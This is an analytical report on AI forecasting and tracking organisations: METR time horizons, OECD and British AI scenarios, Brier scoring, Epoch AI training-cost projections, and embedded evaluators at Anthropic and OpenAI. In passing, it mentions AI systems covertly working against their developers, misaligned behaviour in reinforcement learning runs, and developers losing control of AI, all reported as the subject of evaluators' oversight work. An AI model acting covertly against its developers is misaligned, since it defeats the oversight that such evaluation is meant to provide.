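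ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could raise or lower these horizons by a factor of 2.3. Lowering the current horizon by that much would still leave it at about 17 hours, and the same error would also lower the stall scenario's ceiling. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

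Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive, but it doesn't weaken the case against the stall scenario, because GPT-5's time horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

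A better defence of the scenario is that software suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a program works. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

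This resembles "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stall scenario in which AI gets better at programming and mathematics but little else. However, the AI in that variant loses track of longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with completing a week of software work.

The stall scenario, as written, has proved wrong about software. AI progress could still plateau later, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for this after 2027. But that plateau would start from a much higher level, so a government planning for stalled progress should use the AI of late 2026 as its baseline.

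The evidence for acceleration is less clear. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, trials had produced conflicting results on whether AI helped programmers: in one, they completed tasks 26% faster, while in another, experienced developers became about 20% slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined acceleration at a leading developer. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark measure since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of this speedup but has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

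### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026, updating a set from 2023. Its staff started from six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, effects on jobs, and cooperation between countries.

The original set used only five, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The update keeps this basic design.

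| Scenario | Progress by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption, little disruption |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Wide adoption, many harms hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | New jobs and an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks |

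The OECD paper mostly covers what AI will be able to do, while the British paper also covers the effects on society. Two of the British scenarios can have similar technology but very different economies, which makes them more useful to a labour or finance ministry.

AI progress does not stall in any of the British scenarios. The scenarios also leave out any new British government policy, so that officials can test policies against them. The two papers are not fully independent, since a member of Britain's AI Security Institute was among the OECD's nine interviewees and the institute helped produce the British scenarios.

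### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science also declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't remove it. The OECD's interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions, which supports this argument. A precise figure such as 17% could make officials think they know more than they do.

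Scenarios can still be useful without probabilities, because officials can look for policies that work in all of them. For example, better monitoring of AI capabilities would help a government whether progress slows or accelerates. Probabilities might make this planning worse if officials ignored all but the most likely scenario.

The OECD probably also has a diplomatic reason for not assigning probabilities, although neither paper mentions it. Its member states can agree that superintelligence by 2030 is plausible much more easily than they can agree on whether its probability is 2% or 20%.

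But many decisions depend on that difference. Suppose a government can spend €100 million on preparations that would save €1 billion if progress accelerated and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. An official who has only the four scenarios must guess whether the chance is that high, and may not disclose the guess.

Listing scenarios side by side also makes them look equally likely, which Hobbs and colleagues don't seem to believe. They report in the fourth chapter that the AI performance their experts expected matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", while some experts considered the other two scenarios plausible. The executive summary says only that the experts agreed no scenario could be ruled out, so a minister who reads no further would miss this.

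The paper argues that some new algorithms are "likely" to improve AI before 2030, which counts against a stall. The British report goes further and states as a finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Both are judgements about probability, but they are too vague to score.

The OECD's four scenarios also won't give it a track record in 2030, because they range from a stall in progress to superintelligence and almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Even the failure of the stall scenario for software doesn't count against the OECD.

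Deep uncertainty is a poor reason to give no numbers at all, since forecasters can give wide ranges and revise them often. Hobbs and colleagues put eight questions to each expert, and none asked for a probability. They could have asked the experts how likely each scenario was and published the anonymous answers as a range. Governments would not have had to endorse the numbers, and the scenarios would have been just as useful for testing policies.

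## How their statements about the future differ from specialist forecasts

The AI Index mostly reports the past and repeats other people's projections. The State of AI Report makes yes-or-no predictions for the coming year and the OECD writes scenarios, both without attaching probabilities. The groups rooted in effective altruism usually publish a probability, or at least a range.

| Publisher | A typical statement about the future | Date | Uncertainty given |
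|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Experts expect generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours | 2030 | Quartiles, copied from the Forecasting Research Institute |
| State of AI Report | An AI-led cyberattack steals the weights of a closed frontier model | October 2027 | None |
| OECD | AI carries out digital projects that would take a professional about a month | 2030 | None; one of four scenarios |
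| Epoch AI | The most expensive training run costs about $1 billion | Start of 2027 | A range for the growth rate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80% chance, with a median year and quartiles |

### The forecasts inside the AI Index

The Index's public opinion chapter takes its forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It uses 68 of the panel's forecasts to compare experts with the American public. The two groups agree on AI capabilities in only 9% of cases. When they differ, the public expects slower progress 71% of the time.

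Stanford HAI misreported one of these forecasts. The chapter's highlights state that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, more than four times the median of 18% given in the body text. The lower figure must be correct, because the chapter puts the public's forecast at 10% and the gap between experts and the public at 8.2 percentage points.

Each year, Stanford HAI also publishes faculty members' predictions for the year ahead, separately from the Index. These are individual opinions, closer in form to the State of AI Report's predictions than to LEAP's probabilities.

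### What a Brier score needs

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which gives these Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better):

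superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much better. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, so their confidence would have improved their score slightly.

Scoring forecasts is also more informative than counting how many were on the right side of 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so two of the three medians were on the right side. But their scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 average 0.26, slightly worse than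 the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

A bare prediction can't be given a Brier score because it has no stated probability. The State of AI Report has 33 full hits in 69 predictions, but any Brier score for that record would depend on the confidence a reader assumed. The average would be 0.52 if every prediction were treated as certain, 0.30 at 70% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

Scenarios lack probabilities too, so a reader would have to supply them. The Brier score for several possible outcomes is the sum of the squared errors across all of them. Suppose an official gives each of the OECD's four scenarios a 25% chance. The score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 whichever one happens, so it can't be used to judge whether the official had any insight. If the official instead gives 5% to a stall, 40% to slower progress, 45% to continued progress and 10% to acceleration, the score is 0.475 if progress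 continues and 1.175 if it accelerates.

Someone would still have to decide which scenario had come true, because by 2030 AI progress could match "Progress Slows" in robotics and "Progress Accelerates" in mathematics.

### How a panel arrived at 2050

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a three-year project that repeatedly surveys the same people. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. The institute's paper on the first three surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The superforecasters mostly earned that title in geopolitical forecasting, which doesn't guarantee that they forecast AI well.

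The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

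- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

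The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the medians may come from different people.

The definition is so strict that AI wouldn't meet it even if it beat the best professionals in every office job except one. A footnote to the same results describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the top human on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That raises the standard of performance but allows exceptions, so it could produce a different date.

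The outcome also depends on a vote of the panel. For an earlier LEAP question about the panel's future opinions, the Forecasting Research Institute reported guesses about what panel members would later say as if they were probabilities. It corrected the mistake in *Introducing LEAP* after criticism on the EA Forum. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to describe AI progress as rapid isn't giving a 30% chance of rapid progress, and may think a majority for that view is nearly impossible. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

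The panel's main advantage over one-off surveys is that it can show whether the same people change their minds. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

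In AI Impacts' surveys, which draw new respondents each time, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shift reflects real evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's medians of 2047 and 2050 don't show which explanation is right, since those years were also 21 and 24 years away when the panel answered.

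### The first billion-dollar training run

In October 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that within a year some group would spend over $1 billion "to train a single large-scale model". It graded this a miss in 2024, commenting "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024.

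Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, including two members of the AI Index team, wrote that study. They estimated the training costs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when released. Their preferred method adds the cost of the energy used in a training run to the value the hardware loses during it. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear.

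Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips for $300 million, including servers, and immediately trains a model on them for 90 days. The hardware loses roughly $24 million in value over that time, according to the study's formula. The company still has a valuable cluster afterwards, so counting all $300 million as the model's training cost would be misleading.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, and the cost of frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The projected cost t years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is therefore:

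cost = $40 million × 2.4ᵗ

At the start of 2027, t is about 3.8 and the cost is $1.1 billion, which the study rounds to $1 billion. The growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The trend reaches $1 billion in spring 2026 if the rate is 2.9, and in late 2027 if it is 2.0. Individual models would vary more, because the interval describes the trend line and many models lie well above or below it.

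For October 2024, when the State of AI Report's deadline passed, the same formula gives only about $160 million. Costs would have had to grow almost eightfold a year to reach $1 billion by then. The study came out later, but it used models published up to the end of 2023, so a similar calculation was already possible when the report made its prediction.

Costs have since risen more slowly than the study's central estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The trend would have given about 18 times. Tenfold growth is about 2.0-fold a year, at the bottom of the study's range. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, or about $2 per chip-hour. Both training costs are well short of $1 billion.

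The State of AI Report was right about the direction of costs, and its short deadline made the prediction easy to check. Epoch AI's method predicted the timing much better, although its central date now looks somewhat early. A training run that nobody outside the company responsible has estimated could still have passed the threshold. Epoch AI also supplies most of the evidence for judging its own projection.

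The two publications may have used different definitions of cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that purchase costs for frontier models grow 2.5-fold a year. On that measure, the trend passed $1 billion in mid-2023, before the State of AI Report made its prediction. Counting experiments would also raise the total. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models.

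By late 2026, a leading developer could easily afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. A forecast of total spending would therefore have had to rise much faster than a forecast of spending on single runs.

Extrapolations also become less reliable over longer periods. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an Epoch AI projection that training costs would reach $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" rather than a considered forecast. Cottier and colleagues' trend, published the following month, gives about $15 billion at the start of 2030 and $37 billion at the end.

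Epoch AI has also had to revise its projection of when developers will use up the public text written by people. In 2022 its researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In 2024 they gave a range of 2026 to 2032.

### How specialist forecasts have turned out

Specialist forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. In the 2022 tournament, experts on average gave a 24.6% probability to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and the Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the error.

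LEAP repeated the mistake on a smaller scale. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out, however, that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved.

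The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also soon looked too low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The median expert also thought AI would not manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate until 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 19% as long as its 50% horizon. If the same ratio applies to recent models with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon is already 7.6 hours.

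The AI Digest's survey went better. It asked for forecasts of the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
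| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters came to the survey mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast just as accurately, so expecting rapid progress does not seem to explain the group's accuracy. They also had an easier task than the tournament's participants because they were forecasting only one year ahead, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

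In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate on average than an algorithm that just continued the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the algorithm. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such an algorithm. The result supports Epoch AI's habit of starting from a trend, but gives weaker support for extending one to 2030.

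AI systems may soon make probabilistic forecasts much cheaper. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled humans on its benchmark. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A publisher that can't afford an expert panel could therefore print a reasonable AI-generated probability beside each prediction.

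Long-range forecasts remain the hardest to judge. When the Forecasting Research Institute analysed the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which of those estimates to trust. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

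## Influence on governments, the press and AI companies

Good forecasting is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. Trackers and forecasting groups gain it in four main ways, listed here with the group best known for each: journalists and officials quote them (the AI Index), legislators copy their wording (the OECD), other publications reuse their data (Epoch AI), and AI companies let them examine unreleased models (METR).

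### Quotations in the press and in government

Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, says The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Guardian have cited it, that past editions have "hundreds of academic citations", and that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to it. Its description of the Index's reach includes no readership figures and doesn't identify a decision that the Index changed.

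Two days after the 2026 AI Index launched, The Hill cited it on the gap between experts' and the public's views, in an article about tensions over AI after violent attacks. A day later, Forbes used its findings on medicine in an article about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Associated Press cited the Index in September in a story about China catching up with the United States.

These journalists used the Index for background in stories about other subjects. Readers can then mistake the journalists' own conclusions for Stanford's. For example, the Forbes writer inferred from the Index's adoption figures that more AI in medicine also gives attackers more targets.

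Stanford HAI's list of press mentions also includes a Politico interview with its executive director, Russell Wald, about competition with China and new kinds of models, so the list reflects the institute's standing with reporters as well as the use of the Index.

Benaich calls the State of AI Report the "most widely read and trusted analysis" of AI developments, but the launch page has no readership figures to support this.

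South Korea's government was quick to cite the Index's count of Korean models, but it used the figure to defend its existing programme to build such models.

The science committee of the US House of Representatives met representatives of METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face on 15 September 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

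### The OECD's definition in law

The OECD's clearest effect on legislation comes from its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress put almost the same words into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act's definition.

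The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to say that such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The word "infers" helps distinguish AI from software that only follows rules written by a programmer. The OECD also added "content" to its examples of outputs, which makes clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators.

The EU's final AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the OECD's definition of AI almost word for word. The European Commission had first proposed to define AI by a list of programming techniques. The Act's preamble says the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations, but doesn't name the OECD. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more members than the EU, used nearly the same definition in its 2024 treaty on AI, and the treaty's explanatory report names the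 OECD as the source. California adopted a close variant that year.

A legal definition affects every company that has to work out whether a law applies to it, including those that have never heard of the OECD. However, the OECD's member governments approved this definition, and most EU countries are members, so they had helped agree the wording before they wrote it into European law. The definition's adoption is also little evidence that the charts and databases on OECD.AI are influential, because legislators could copy the definition without using them.

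### Compute thresholds and Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's connection to legislation is much looser. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. None of these texts names Epoch AI. Epoch AI tracks how much computation goes into training models, but that isn't evidence that its data determined the thresholds.

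Epoch AI's estimates become more useful once a law sets a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold. They can work this out from their own records, but outsiders have to estimate. If Epoch AI puts a model at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and rates the estimate "Confident", meaning accurate within a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵. Because that range extends below the threshold, the estimate can't prove that the developer broke the law by failing to notify the Commission. But it gives the EU's AI Office, one of Epoch AI's clients and partners, a good reason to ask the developer about the model.

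### The same data in several reports

Many people who have never visited Epoch AI's website have seen its figures in other publications.

| Publication | Material from EA-rooted groups |
|---|---|
| AI Index 2026 | Epoch AI's data on models, compute, chips and data-centre power; the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts |
| State of AI Report 2026 | Epoch AI's data on falling costs and solved mathematics problems; METR's findings on the attack on Hugging Face |
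| OECD scenarios for 2030 | Epoch AI's growth rates and test scores; METR's time horizons |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Epoch AI's data on training compute; METR's time horizons |

The AI Index depends on these groups more than its acknowledgements suggest. Stanford HAI lists Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain as a contributor to the research chapter. It doesn't thank the Forecasting Research Institute for data, although the public opinion chapter uses the institute's forecasts. That chapter's list of contributors includes Connacher Murphy and Nadja Flechner, who worked on the institute's expert panel, but it doesn't give anyone's affiliation.

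Benaich's State of AI Report cites Epoch AI's collection of open mathematics problems as evidence of progress in science. The collection recorded nine solutions, four by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

The OECD paper shows how a figure can lose its context when another report cites it. Hobbs and colleagues cite Epoch AI for three annual growth rates in frontier models since 2010: 2.4-fold for parameters, 2.6-fold for training data and more than fourfold for training compute. For language models, compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the first two rates imply that compute grew about 6.2-fold a year (2.4 × 2.6). The most likely explanation is that the rates describe different sets of models or different years, but a minister's adviser who reads only the OECD paper can't check this.

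The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most official of the four. Governments commissioned the series after Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the contributors include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

The safety report and the OECD scenarios have close ties. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio and thank five members of the safety report's writing team. Both publications also use METR's time horizons, so if they agree that AI agents are improving quickly, a government should treat that largely as a single finding.

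Some readers use different sources for different purposes. CFG, a Brussels think tank, prepared a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It took its expectations about larger training runs from Epoch AI, its material on society from the AI Index, and its account of the risks from the International AI Safety Report. These choices suit each source's strengths, although the AI Index itself relies on Epoch AI for its charts of training compute.

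Reprinting probably gives these figures more weight with officials, even if nobody has rechecked them. A civil servant may hesitate to base a briefing on figures from a small charity with one dominant funder, but can cite the OECD or Stanford without much explanation. If Epoch AI's compute estimates are too high, as Kaplan says they have been for Anthropic's models, everyone who reprints them repeats the error.

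### METR inside Anthropic

Public data can't answer some of the most important questions about AI. The AI Index's co-chairs write that independent testing doesn't always confirm the results developers report. Evaluators who get access from the companies can see much more.

METR's access to AI companies' models grew quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. Readers may therefore wonder what METR had to leave out, even if its account is completely honest.

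In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

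The first big test of these terms was METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

By contrast, METR had reported that, with a few marked exceptions, redactions in the February to March exercise covered nothing important to its conclusions. The subjects differ, so this difference doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive. Deeper access may give the public better conclusions but less of the evidence behind them, because it exposes evaluators to more trade secrets.

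On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask why parts of the METR report were missing. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

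The exchange is unusually direct evidence of METR's influence, since an elected committee wrote to a company about a specific report 22 days after its publication. It also shows the limits of that influence, since METR could enter Anthropic's offices but could not take the evidence to Parliament, and the committee did not obtain it by asking.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a promise similar to Amodei's on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations, whose tasks are narrower than the promise suggested.

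| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
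| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Critics compared this with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has missed.

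OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the questions they will study but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, because Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An OpenAI employee who learned of a problem in conversation could investigate it without the company's confirmation, but an assessor with four months and a list of approved contacts may not be able to.

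One valuable safeguard in the arrangement is that readers will at least know which questions the assessors couldn't answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

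Access also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods, and that reproducing a test may require a copy of the model, EconoTimes reports.

### Is METR independent enough?

Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

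Some of the evidence for the first came from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

The October terms partly address this. METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and it takes no money from AI companies. But the two sides still have social ties, six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and the access is still voluntary. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and government backing, and a bank can't remove them.

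The November report doesn't settle whether METR is independent either. METR published the alarming finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and didn't soften it, but the finding also fits Anthropic's own message. In the letter to Byrne, White cited the accelerating pace of AI progress as the reason Amodei had called on companies to slow down. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, or should hold back a profitable model, would be a much better test of METR's independence.

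### What a citation count would miss

The obvious way to compare the publishers' reach is to count their citations in policy documents. Commercial databases such as Overton collect these documents and could be searched the same way for each publisher. Stanford HAI's "hundreds of academic citations" can't be used for this comparison because it is a rounded total for one publisher and counts citations in scholarly work.

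Even a careful count of citations would credit the publisher an official happened to read, which may not be the source of the estimate. Suppose 30 policy documents cite the AI Index and 15 others cite Epoch AI. If 10 of the 30 use the Index for an Epoch AI estimate, then 25 documents rely on Epoch AI's work and only 20 on other material in the Index, but the count would rank the Index first.

A citation count would also miss most of the influence described above. A law that copies the OECD's definition usually doesn't cite it, and a company that changes its safety tests after a private conversation with METR leaves no public record. Citations also don't show agreement, since a document that quotes the State of AI Report to dispute it counts the same as one that bases a policy on it.

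### People who cross over

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the AI Index's steering committee and used to co-direct the Index. At the OECD, he co-chaired the expert group behind its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. He also briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI in July 2023.

When the same concerns appear in a speech by Anthropic, a Stanford report and an OECD framework, they may therefore not have come from three separate groups of people.

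Ian Hogarth had co-written five editions of the State of AI Report when Britain made him chair of its new AI taskforce in June 2023. That April, he had called in a widely read newspaper essay for slowing the race to build what he called "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The State of AI Report surely helped to make Hogarth known as someone who followed the field closely, but he was also a successful entrepreneur and investor, and the essay probably mattered more to his appointment by a government worried about safety. His career is good evidence that governments recruit from this small community, but it does little to show that anyone in government acted on the report's contents.

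People from EA-rooted groups have also become government officials. In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano, co-founder of AI Impacts, head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. Elham Tabassi, who led work on the US government's risk management framework for AI, has since left government and is now at the Brookings Institution and on the AI Index's steering committee.

### One funder, or many interested companies

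The main complaint about the influence of EA-rooted groups is that so much of it depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A funder can affect a debate without interfering with results, by choosing which questions to fund. In 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics saw this as one donor's concerns about catastrophic AI becoming federal policy.

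There are reasonable replies to concerns about Coefficient Giving's funding. Governments and universities were paying little for this research when Coefficient Giving began funding it, so much of the data would not exist without that money. Epoch AI publishes its databases and methods, so sceptics can check them. And if the funder's fears had biased the forecasts, they should have overestimated the speed of AI progress, but panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute have mostly underestimated it. This evidence is only moderately strong, since many of the panellists have no connection with the funder.

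The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, did more damage to Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only then, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

In January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. A developer that has the answers can train a model on them or use them to choose which version to release.

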